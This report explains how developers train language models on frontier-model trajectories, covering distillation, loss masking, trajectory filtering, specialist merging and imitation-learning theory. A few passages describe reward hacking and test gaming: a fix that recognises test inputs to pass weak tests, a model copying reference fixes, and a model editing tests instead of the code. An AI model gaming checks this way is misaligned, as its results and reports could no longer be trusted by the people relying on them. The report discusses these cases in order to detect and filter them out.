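# Using frontier-model outputs as expert training data: distillation, provenance and inherited behaviour

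## What it means to use model outputs as expert data

Using model outputs as expert data means training a language model to imitate work produced by a language model, where developers once used the work of human experts. A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. This makes it fluent but not yet good at following instructions or repairing programs, so developers then train it on examples of these tasks done well. For the first chat models, people wrote those examples. In *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, a lecture on this later stage of training, Lambert judges that model-written examples have since "largely won" for teaching models to follow instructions, although developers still use human work to start teaching new abilities.

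### Expert records and their replacement

A human expert record may be a solved problem with its working, a coding session, or a sequence of actions such as the moves in a game. For example, OpenAI commissioned biology PhDs to compare laboratory methods for measuring how variants of regulatory DNA affect gene expression, and to recommend one for a budget under $50,000. According to The Information's *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?*, the company paid at least 300 people in several fields $100 an hour to answer questions like this, and each answer took about two hours, so it cost roughly $200.

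Other experts cost more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) write in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* that an expert solution to a very hard problem could cost $1,000 or more. Their source for that figure, a 2025 Scientific American article, describes a $7,500 reward for each problem a mathematician could devise that OpenAI's o4-mini model could not solve. Because the reward paid for test questions rather than training solutions, the $1,000 figure is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate.

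Human experts are expensive, and they also read and write slowly. *SynAct* (2026), a paper on training agents with occasional expert advice, points out that a method that needs more expert input as the training set grows becomes steadily more expensive to run. Training sets have grown a great deal. Lambert puts Stanford's Alpaca dataset of 2023 at 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset of 2025, at 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. At $200 each, 1.2 million human answers would cost $240 million.

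The last reason is that experts leave things out. A person writing for other people will put "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain" and skip the algebra, but a model that works by writing out its reasoning needs those steps. Human solutions also rarely show false starts and corrections. Mendes and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, directly on human solutions to 417 competition problems, each of which it had failed 32 times. The training made the model worse on new problems. In *LeAct*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) call game engines, planners and theorem provers "silent" experts because these programs output a near-optimal action without any reasoning. A language model's output can include the reasoning, at whatever length the developer wants.

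### The vocabulary

The *teacher* is the model whose outputs or scores train another model, the *student*. A *trajectory*, or trace, is the record of one attempt at a task. It contains the reasoning, the actions, any tool results and the final answer. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) writes a trajectory as a chain, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$, where each $s$ is the state of the work and each $a$ is the action taken in that state. For a language model, the state is usually the text so far.

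A model's *base model* is the set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that its developer started from when fine-tuning it. Two models may or may not share one.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) raises the probability a model gives to a fixed set of example outputs. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model instead makes its own attempts, a test or a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. RL stalls on problems that are too hard. Mendes and colleagues note that if no attempt succeeds, the rewards are all zero and training gets no signal. This is why a model often needs to learn from demonstrations, called *expert seed data*, before it improves by its own practice.

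In the strict sense of *distillation*, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. Most people now use the word more loosely, to mean training a weaker model on a stronger one's text. Distillation is *off-policy* when the student learns from text the teacher wrote, and *on-policy* when the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. In *self-distillation*, the same model is both student and teacher, but the teacher usually has extra information or an earlier version of the weights. Mendes and colleagues used self-distillation to repair the human solutions. They showed the model each solution, had it write out the full reasoning, and then trained the same model on that text with the solution hidden. This introduced a new flaw, because a model that can see the answer sometimes forces its derivation to reach it.

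*Provenance* means which person or model wrote a piece of training data, under what instructions, and how the developer filtered it.

### The SFT loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For SFT it is the negative sum of the log-probabilities of the demonstrated tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the demonstration, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, assigns to $y_t$.

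Suppose a demonstration has three tokens, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and they add up to a loss of about 3.22. Most of the loss comes from the third token, so training pushes hardest to raise that token's probability. The loss is also the negative logarithm of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04, which is the chance that the student would have written the whole demonstration unaided, so lowering the loss raises that chance.

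The formula doesn't account for whether a token is correct or who wrote it. A mistaken token in the demonstration changes the weights in the same way as a correct one, and Mendes and colleagues criticize the loss for this. Tokens from a surgeon and a chatbot also go through the same arithmetic, so the author can affect training only through the choice of tokens.

### A bug fix, from attempt to training row

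An example task is to fix a Python function, `mean`, that divides the sum of a list by the list's length. It crashes on an empty list and should return 0 instead.

The developer gives the task to the teacher, along with tools for reading files, editing them and running tests. The teacher opens the file, works out that the length is zero, adds a line that returns 0 early, runs the tests and writes a short summary. The developer then runs a second set of tests that the teacher never had access to. If the fix fails them, the developer throws the trajectory away. If it passes, the trajectory becomes one row of training data:

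| Piece of the row, in order | Where it came from | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| The task: `mean([])` crashes and should return 0 | Developer | Context only |
| The command that opens `stats.py` | Teacher | Learned |
| The contents of `stats.py` | Tool | Context only |
| Reasoning: an empty list has length zero, so return early | Teacher | Learned |
| The edit: `if not xs: return 0` | Teacher | Learned |
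| The command that runs the tests | Teacher | Learned |
| The test output: 3 passed | Tool | Context only |
| The summary of the fix | Teacher | Learned |

The student reads all eight pieces, but the loss counts only the tokens in the five that the teacher wrote. To do this, the training code multiplies each term of the sum by 1 or 0:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(u_t \mid u_{<t})$$

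Here $u$ is the whole row, and $m_t$ is 1 for a learned token and 0 for context. The mask leaves out file contents and test results because the tools will supply them in real use, and a student trained to predict "3 passed" would be practising how to make up test results.

Which tokens count toward the loss is a design choice. Mangannavar and colleagues trained a small model to choose which of 21 repair agents to run next on a faulty formal plan, and computed the loss only on the one token per decision that names the agent. They say earlier agent projects typically trained on the full text of the trajectory. Like the second set of tests above, their external checker was used to select which of the teacher's trajectories to keep and was not part of the loss.

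Such a check verifies the final result but provides little information about the steps that led to it. If the teacher had first edited the wrong file and then undone the change, the trajectory would still have passed, and the student would learn the wrong edit along with its correction. Worse, a fix that only recognises the test inputs and returns the expected values can pass a weak set of tests. This is *reward hacking*, scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The finished row also doesn't show which model wrote it or how many failed attempts the developer discarded, so this provenance is lost unless the developer records it separately.

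### From soft targets to imitation, 2015 to 2023

Distillation began as a way to make models smaller. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to match a large one's probabilities, which they called soft targets, as well as the correct labels. The reasoning was that a good model's wrong answers hold information. An image classifier will seldom mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that error is still many times more probable than mistaking it for a carrot, and a bare label of "BMW" leaves this out. With $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $k$ running over the possible answers, the loss becomes

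$$-\sum_{k} q(k \mid x)\,\log p_\theta(k \mid x).$$

They also flattened both sets of probabilities (raising the "temperature") so that the small ones would count for more. On handwritten digits, a small network trained on labels alone made 146 test errors. With soft targets it made 74, close to the large network's 67. Then they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After one manual correction to its overall tendency to answer "3", the student recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set.

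Matching the teacher's probability for each possible answer suits classification, but translation has far too many possible output sequences to sum over. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, instead had the teacher translate the training set and trained the student on those translations with the ordinary loss. The approximation was crude, since for German and English the one translation they kept held on average 1.3 percent of the teacher's total probability. Even so, their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality. This step turned distillation into a way of producing data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a developer can see only the teacher's text, the target has all its weight on one token at each position, and distillation reduces to supervised fine-tuning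 (SFT).

By 2022 the aim had shifted from compression to replacing annotators. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wrote 175 seed tasks by hand, then prompted GPT-3 to produce more by showing it eight instructions at a time, six written by people and two by the model. After filtering out near-duplicates, they had 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples. They then trained GPT-3 on its own outputs, using the prompts only as context. Its score for overlap with reference answers on unseen tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9, compared with 40.8 for an OpenAI model trained on human annotations. One co-author checked 200 of the examples and found that only 58 percent had a correct output. The data still helped, partly because GPT-3 before this training barely followed instructions and often did not stop writing, and examples in the right format fix those problems even when their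 content is wrong.

The best-known warning came a year later. Open models trained on ChatGPT's answers seemed to have nearly caught up with it, and *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they had. The researchers fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On benchmarks of knowledge, factual questions and coding, however, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and some did worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not the facts behind it, and raters without expertise or much time missed the errors. Imitation worked far better on a narrow task. Training on about 6,000 generated question-and-answer pairs in the style of one factual benchmark brought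 accuracy on that benchmark close to ChatGPT's.

That result still holds as a lesson about measurement, since a student can sound like its teacher long before it is as capable. It is now less reliable as a forecast, because the students were small, the broad data were mostly ordinary chat, and the teacher belonged to a generation that Lambert considers too unreliable to write training data at all. He thinks the practice only began to work with models of GPT-4's class. Later teachers, such as DeepSeek-R1, also write out long reasoning for a student to copy.

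So there are three questions to ask of the evidence from newer models. Does a student trained on the data do the task as well as one trained on experts' work, on a measure that style doesn't affect? Does the student pick up the teacher's errors and shortcuts, including those that pass the check? If two teachers' trajectories pass the same check, does it matter which teacher produced the data?

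## How developers generate and use model-written trajectories

Most of the public evidence on these questions comes from developers' own technical reports. The turning point was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek fine-tuned small models from two other families, Qwen and Llama, on roughly 800,000 samples. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that this was plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the teacher's text, without R1's token probabilities. Any developer who could obtain enough of a strong model's output could therefore do the same.

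A technical report is good evidence that a developer used a method and that the resulting model worked well enough to release, but weak evidence that the method beat the alternatives. Developers rarely train the same model on data from another source, such as human experts or a different teacher, so the few controlled comparisons in these reports and related papers deserve more weight than the headline scores.

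### Collecting tasks and running the teacher

Developers start with tasks whose results a program can check. Reflection AI, an American developer, gathered several million such tasks from public code repositories, commercial vendors and its own generators, then cut them to nearly one million for RL, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). To make a coding task, it took a repository as it stood before some past change, described the change in words, and wrote tests that had to fail on the old code and pass on the new. For tasks in a command-line terminal, a script containing the reference solution had to succeed in all five runs, and a script that did nothing had to fail in all five. An earlier version of Reflection AI's model then worked through a subset of the tasks to produce the SFT data.

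The teacher usually attempts each task more than once. *Marathoner* (2026), a project on agents that work for very long stretches, gave 53,000 synthetic tasks to Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Kimi K3 attempted every task in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and relays their results). The project kept the 40,820 trajectories that passed every unit test. If Kimi K3 made one attempt per task in each harness, about three quarters of its attempts failed.

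According to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta trained a small model for home computers partly on trajectories that its much larger Muse Spark had already produced during RL. It kept trajectories that scored above a threshold and favoured those from late in training, when Muse Spark was more capable. It also removed trajectories that revealed which model had produced them, so that the smaller model wouldn't identify itself as Muse Spark. This is sensible, but it also removes the clearest evidence of where the data came from.

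A teacher model from another developer may not show its reasoning. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a paper on customer-support agents, describes one workaround. The researchers ran GPT-5.5 on logs of real support conversations and had it write a draft, a critique of the draft, and a final reply. The student model can learn to imitate all three. The critique substitutes for the hidden reasoning but may not match how GPT-5.5 reached its answer.

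### Checking the results

The share of trajectories that developers keep depends on the check as well as the teacher. In *Fisher-R1* (2026), a project on statistical hypothesis testing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 4,611 analyses and the researchers kept 3,851 (83.5 percent). An analysis had to end in the correct decision to reject or not reject a hypothesis. This check is much weaker than a suite of unit tests, because a flawed analysis can easily reach the correct decision when there are only two options.

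Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, judged success differently for each type of task. A code repair had to pass the tests that the bug had broken, keep passing the tests that already worked, and end in a clean submission. In one of their task sets, the median problem had four broken tests and 1,372 working ones. A terminal task had to get full marks from its checking program. They collected 1,590 successful trajectories on 489 tasks, or about three per task.

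Where no test exists, developers usually have another model check the trajectories. In the customer-support project, a judge model compared each reply with the evidence the agent had retrieved, and the researchers dropped any trajectory in which it flagged a reply for unsupported claims. They also dropped conversations that never reached a final action, which left 8,178 trajectories.

Some trajectories pass the check using methods the developer doesn't want the student to learn. The Korean developer Motif Technologies says in its technical report on *Motif 3* (2026) that it removed coding trajectories in which the model passed the tests by copying the reference fix it had found in a repository or elsewhere.

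### Repairing failures

Discarding failed trajectories is simple, but it skews the training set towards easy tasks, because the teacher fails most often on hard ones. It also leaves the student with few examples of how to recover from a mistake.

Motif Technologies made training data from its model's failures. It first trained a preliminary model by SFT and had it attempt agent tasks. It then located the decisions in failed trajectories where the model tended to go wrong, generated similar situations, and obtained a corrected action or continuation for each. In the earlier `mean` example, if the preliminary model had edited the tests instead of `stats.py`, the corrected example would contain everything up to that edit, followed by the right edit. Motif then set the preliminary model aside and trained the final one from the pretrained weights on these corrections, complete trajectories and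 other data. The corrections addressed its own model's mistakes, which may be quite different from those of a stronger teacher.

Two robotics projects measured how much it helps to train a model on recoveries from errors. In one, *Guava* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 controlled a simulated robot arm through tools such as "grasp" and "align". The researchers went back to points partway through successful runs, introduced a fault such as a dropped object or missed grasp, and had GPT-5.4 recover. These recoveries made up 714 of the 2,268 trajectories they used to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. Its success rate rose from 22.2 to 87.1 percent, close to GPT-5.4's 90.4 percent. The same model reached 79.3 percent when trained on 2,268 trajectories with ordinary successes in place of the recoveries. Almost all of the difference came from tasks unlike those in training, where the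 recoveries raised success from 77.1 to 90.8 percent. On familiar tasks, the gain was one percentage point.

In *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), some of the teacher's responses relied on memory that the student would not have. Leaving those responses out of the loss raised a student's success rate from 18.1 to 55.2 percent. Rewriting them and keeping the rewrites a judge accepted raised it to 64.6 percent. The rewritten dataset was larger, so the student trained on it also trained for longer. When the two students were compared after a similar number of training steps, the lead was five points instead of nine, which suggests that nearly half the advantage came from the extra training.

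### Choosing which turns to imitate

In the bug-fix example, the loss counted every token the teacher wrote, but many developers now exclude some of those tokens. For the search agent *Iris* (2026), researchers first removed whole trajectories that were repetitive or too easy, then had a judge model label each remaining turn "keep" or "mask". Masked turns stayed in the context but did not count toward the loss, like the tool results in the bug-fix example. The researchers capped masking at 10 percent of the turns in each trajectory so that the judge would not be too strict.

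Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back to Move Forward*, used measured results to choose training targets. Their agent makes pictures that must satisfy several requirements, such as the number and position of objects. At each step it can generate a new image, edit any earlier one, ask for guidance or submit. GPT-5.5 produced 1,000 trajectories, and a checking model scored every image. An edit became a training target only if it scored higher than the image it started from. A newly generated image, unless it was the first, had to score higher than the best so far. The 800 training prompts yielded 3,473 targets, including 1,076 edits.

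The bad edits stayed in the context with their low scores, but the mask $m_t$ was 0 on their tokens, even if the trajectory later succeeded. Suppose the teacher fixes the number of cats but loses the red hat, then goes back to the earlier image and tries a different edit that works. Training teaches the student to make the recovery but not the failed edit, which it sees only as context.

Sandha and colleagues were even more selective. They started from NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-parameter model, which they thought reasoned well but failed tasks through small errors in how it acted, such as repeating a step that had already failed or stopping too early. They cut their 1,590 trajectories into 3,767 rows, each containing the history up to some turn, with the oldest turns removed if it exceeded 64,000 tokens. They chose some of the turns in each row and applied the imitation loss only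 to the tokens in those turns that ended the reasoning, called a tool or ended the turn. These were less than 6 percent of all tokens. Context made up 83 percent, and the reasoning in the chosen turns another 11 percent. A separate penalty kept the student's probabilities for that reasoning close to the original Nemotron's, so that the student would copy the teacher's actions without adopting its way of reasoning.

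Counting trajectories or rows would give a misleading picture of what the student mainly learned from. One pool of 188 trajectories on 33 software tasks supplied 51.3 percent of the tokens the student imitated, while a pool of 969 trajectories supplied 26.8 percent.

The finished model scored 69.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. NVIDIA reported 60.7 for the original model, but Sandha and colleagues measured 63.3 when they ran it, so the like-for-like gain is 5.8 points. They used a subset of the same benchmark to choose which saved version to release, which may slightly inflate the result.

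A second run on the same rows with the same loss scored only 63.5. Its changes to the weights were so small that rounding the weights for release erased most of the update, whereas the successful run had allowed for this rounding during training. The trajectories alone were not enough to produce the gain. The paper calls the teacher only "a stronger teacher model", so readers can't tell which model's behaviour the student copied.

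### Selecting by success or by quality score

*A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Han, 2026) found no measurable benefit from keeping only successful trajectories, a practice that seems so obviously right that developers rarely test it. Han fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on different selections from 67,074 coding trajectories, 47.9 percent of them successful. Training on 500 successful trajectories gave a loss of 0.479 on held-out trajectories, compared with 0.474 for 500 random ones, roughly half of which were failures.

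This result doesn't show whether the student would fix more bugs. Han measured loss because a 7-billion-parameter model solves almost none of the benchmark's real tasks. The loss reflects how well the student predicts an expert agent's next tokens, and a failed attempt contains many of the same sensible steps and phrases as a successful one.

Han also ranked the successful trajectories by quality, using a score that favoured short solutions with few repeated errors, varied actions, and good use of what the tools returned. With 500 trajectories, choosing the best-ranked ones lowered the loss by only 0.7 percent compared with random selection. With 2,000, the reduction was 3.6 percent, which was statistically significant. However, Han measured these reductions on test trajectories in the top tenth by the same quality score. On randomly chosen test trajectories, the two models had almost the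 same loss, 0.3943 with quality-ranked training data and 0.3939 with random data. On the lowest-ranked ones, the model trained on quality-ranked data did worse. The student seems to have become better at predicting trajectories like those in its training set, which does not mean it became better at programming.

The amount of data had a clearer effect. Going from 500 to 1,000 random trajectories cut the loss by 12.6 percent, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 cut it by another 6.5 percent. Han's results favour collecting more trajectories over ranking those already collected when the student is small and has little data.

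### From SFT to reinforcement learning

The SFT phase is often short. Reflection AI used it to teach Beam the chat format, tool-call syntax and basic reasoning habits, and relied on RL for most of the improvement. All of Beam's post-training took four weeks and generated more than 100 million attempts.

The demonstrations still affect how well RL works. Before RL, Motif ran its SFT model on each problem four to eight times and removed the problems it never solved or solved too consistently. RL gets little signal from a problem when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. A model trained on better demonstrations can solve more of the hard problems at least occasionally, so more of them can be used for RL.

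Changes to seed data can leave a model's score unchanged after SFT but affect how fast it improves during RL. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes one such case, in which Reflection AI rewrote the reasoning in its chat demonstrations to be more concise and less formulaic. The model's score at the end of SFT stayed the same, but it then rose much faster under an identical RL recipe. This comparison, one of the few controlled ones in the report, suggests that a developer who judges seed data only by the score right after SFT may choose the wrong set.

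### Merging specialists from one base model

In 2026 many developers began using specialised copies of one model as teachers. They train each copy by RL in a single area, such as mathematics or coding, then merge the results into one student by on-policy distillation. The teachers are usually the same size as the student. Hugging Face traces the change to the fact that skills a model gains in one RL stage tend to fade in the next. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) points out that if a model is instead trained on everything at once, updates from different subjects can conflict. DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra were both trained with separate teachers in this way, and Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten.

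Each of the student's attempts goes to the specialist for that kind of task, and the loss at one token is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary, $p_\theta$ is the student's distribution and $q$ is the specialist's, both given the text so far. Suppose the student has written the line that checks for an empty list, and gives "return" and "raise" a probability of 0.5 each as the next word. The coding specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the student moves to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.04.

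Reflection AI computes this sum over the whole vocabulary, while Motif uses only the token the student wrote. If that token was "raise", the signal is ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61, and training makes "raise" less likely. Neither developer uses a test result or reward at this stage, so the student learns only from the specialists' probabilities.

Copies of one model make convenient teachers because they share a vocabulary and chat format, which lets the trainer compare probabilities token by token. They also tend to give high probability to similar continuations. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) measures the overlap between the teacher's and student's most likely next tokens, and treats low overlap as a sign that the student will have difficulty learning from the teacher.

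Reflection AI merged two specialists, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for conversation and safety. Its report compares the merged student with both:

| Benchmark | Agent specialist | Conversation specialist | Merged student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 77.7 | – | 80.1 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
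| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |

A dash marks a specialist that did not teach that kind of task. The student kept nearly all of both specialists' abilities, with the largest loss on DeepSWE. Reflection AI also tried SFT alone, on the specialists' seed data and text the specialists had written, but this didn't recover the performance of both. Closing the gap required on-policy distillation.

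The extra training may not always be necessary. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes specialists that share a base model, runs each over a few hundred of its own answers, and then combines them by solving a least-squares problem for each layer. The combined model was more accurate on average than either specialist. Developers still need training when the teacher and student differ in size or design, as Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer do.

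Even with a sibling teacher, a student's data can derive partly from outside models. Motif made all seven of its specialists from one SFT model, and it drew that model's training data mainly from NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets, which include distilled software-engineering trajectories. Text from an outside model can therefore influence every specialist, and through them the student, even though no outside model takes part in the merge.

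## What theory predicts about learning from a model's outputs

Developers' reports show that training on a model's trajectories can work, but few isolate why it works or when it will stop working. Theory makes more precise predictions, though under assumptions that real training only partly meets. The most useful results concern how a student's errors grow with task length, how variety shrinks when models train on their predecessors' output, and what happens when teacher and student start from the same weights.

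### How small errors compound

A student trained by SFT learns what the teacher did in the situations the teacher encountered, but in use its own actions determine which situations it faces. If it edits the wrong file at step 3, every later step has a history that appears in no demonstration, and its training guarantees nothing about its error rate on those steps.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on the damage. Two of the three researchers had proved it earlier. Let $T$ be the number of steps in the task and $\varepsilon$ the student's average error rate in states that the expert visits. If each bad step costs at most 1, the student's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$.

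The student can leave the expert's path only by making a first slip. If the chance of a slip at step $t$ is $\varepsilon_t$, and at most $T$ steps can go badly after a slip, then the expected number of extra bad steps is at most $T(\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_T)$. The slip rates average $\varepsilon$, so they add up to $T\varepsilon$, and the bound is $T^2\varepsilon$.

Suppose the student slips on 1 percent of steps and the task has 50 steps. If it never recovers, step $t$ is bad if the student has slipped by then, which has probability $1 - 0.99^t$. The expected number of bad steps over the whole task is about 11. If the student recovers at once, each step has a 1 percent chance of being bad, and the expected number is 0.5. For a 100-step task, the expected numbers are 37 and 1. The bound allows 25 bad steps in the 50-step task because it also covers students whose slips all come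 at the start.

Most tasks lie between these extremes. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, which grows linearly with task length when $u$ is fixed. If one wrong action adds at most five bad steps, the 50-step task has at most 2.5 bad steps on average. However, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in states the student itself reaches, which ordinary SFT neither measures nor reduces.

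### Labelling the student's own states

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In the first round the expert performs the task and the learner trains on the record. In each later round the learner performs the task, the expert labels every state it reached with the action the expert would have taken there, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. In early rounds the expert can also take some of the steps itself, so that a weak learner doesn't spend all its time in hopeless states. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the learners has an extra cost of at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error that any single policy could achieve on the states from all the rounds. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.)

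Experiments in two video games show how an imitator can fail in situations its demonstrations don't cover. In a kart race, training an ordinary imitator on more laps of human driving did not make it fall off the track less often, because the laps were nearly alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The ordinary imitator often got stuck against an obstacle because no demonstration started from that position.

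The guarantee requires an expert who is available to label any state, and the analysis assumes a loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which a neural network does not have. If an agent makes a mistake it cannot recover from, such as deleting the only copy of a file, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the growth is quadratic again.

### When copying the record is enough

For more than a decade, many researchers treated the quadratic bound as the standard argument against plain imitation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the quadratic growth depends partly on how the older analysis measures error. That analysis holds the average error per step fixed as the task gets longer. The SFT loss adds up over a whole demonstration, so it controls the chance that the student departs from the teacher's path at any point.

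If a teacher always does the same thing in the same state, a student with a total loss of 0.05 on a demonstration has a probability of $e^{-0.05}$, or about 95 percent, of reproducing all of it unaided. In the other 5 percent or so of runs, the student departs from the teacher's path and can lose at most the full value of the task. On a pass-or-fail task, its success rate is therefore at most about five percentage points below the teacher's, whether the demonstration has 50 tokens or 5,000.

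This is consistent with the 1 percent example, where the loss over 50 steps comes to about 0.5 and the student completes only 61 percent of runs without a slip. The disagreement is over whether longer tasks must raise the total loss. Foster and colleagues prove that they need not, provided the student uses the same weights at every step, as language models do. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between the expert's expected score and the student's is at most

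$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose among, and $R$ is the largest possible total score. The formula depends on task length $T$ only through $R$. If every step can win or lose a point, then $R = T$ and the gap grows linearly with length. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no method that queries the expert during training can do better in general. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap. Their results on language generation mostly agreed, though less clearly.

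The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the teacher is deterministic. A language model that samples its tokens is not, and the error then falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. For such a teacher, the number of demonstrations needed again grows with the square of the length when every step earns a score. The second assumption is that some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher exactly, which theorists call *realizability*.

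### When the student cannot match the teacher

Often no choice of weights lets a small student reproduce a much larger teacher. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) constructs cases in which a good student exists but SFT picks a worse one, whose squared distance from the teacher grows in proportion to the length of the output. The paper also shows that any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token has this weakness in the worst case. This includes the objectives of DAgger-like methods, so querying the teacher during training doesn't always fix the problem.

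On-policy distillation may still help in practice. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) made teachers by applying RL to a base model, then trained fresh copies of that base model to imitate them, so the students could certainly match their teachers. On arithmetic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems, SFT reached the teacher's accuracy, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. When the demonstrations came from a source the student probably could not match, such as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, SFT fell well short of the teacher.

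Their explanation concerns which answers the training data contain. Suppose a strong teacher solves a problem in a compressed style 95 percent of the time and writes out every step in the other 5 percent, and the student can learn only the step-by-step style. Then 95 percent of the teacher's demonstrations teach the student little. If the student instead writes the solutions and the teacher scores them, the student can write step-by-step solutions and learn from the scores which ones are good. This method works only if the teacher's scores favour correct answers among those the student can write, which their theorem assumes.

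Teachers also make mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the teacher as an ideal expert that takes a random wrong action with probability $\eta$ at each step. The student sees only the noisy version but must perform like the ideal one. When the student trains on recorded trajectories, the data needed grows roughly as $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, because a trajectory of $T$ steps contains no noise with probability $(1-\eta)^T$. At 1 percent noise, the factor is 1.7 for 50 steps, about 150 for 500 and about 23,000 for 1,000. If the student acts and the noisy teacher labels the states it reaches, the data needed grows only with the square of the trajectory length, so going from 50 steps to 1,000 multiplies it by 400. The student must still be able to match the ideal expert, and the cleanest versions of the proofs assume that the trainer knows the noise.

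Plain SFT looks adequate when a capable, reliable teacher shares the student's base model and there is one teacher to copy. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from on-policy distillation when the teacher and student had the same architecture. Sriraman and colleagues cite reports that it beats SFT in that setting, but their own experiments are easier to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding. With a clean teacher, their method performed about as well as SFT. The large gap appeared only when they corrupted 20 percent of the teacher's actions or sampled its text at a temperature of 4, which is far noisier than a developer would choose.

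### Forward and reverse KL

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes the method's purpose as closing the gap between fixed demonstrations and the histories a student encounters in use. Because the teacher scores the student's own text, a student that starts to edit the tests in the `mean` example gets the teacher's guidance while making that mistake.

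The trainer must also choose how to compare the two sets of probabilities. Reflection AI merged its specialists with the reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, q)$. The forward KL swaps the student's distribution, $p_\theta$, and the teacher's, $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p_\theta(v)}.$$

Forward KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it penalises a student that misses something the teacher might produce. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it penalises a student that produces things the teacher wouldn't.

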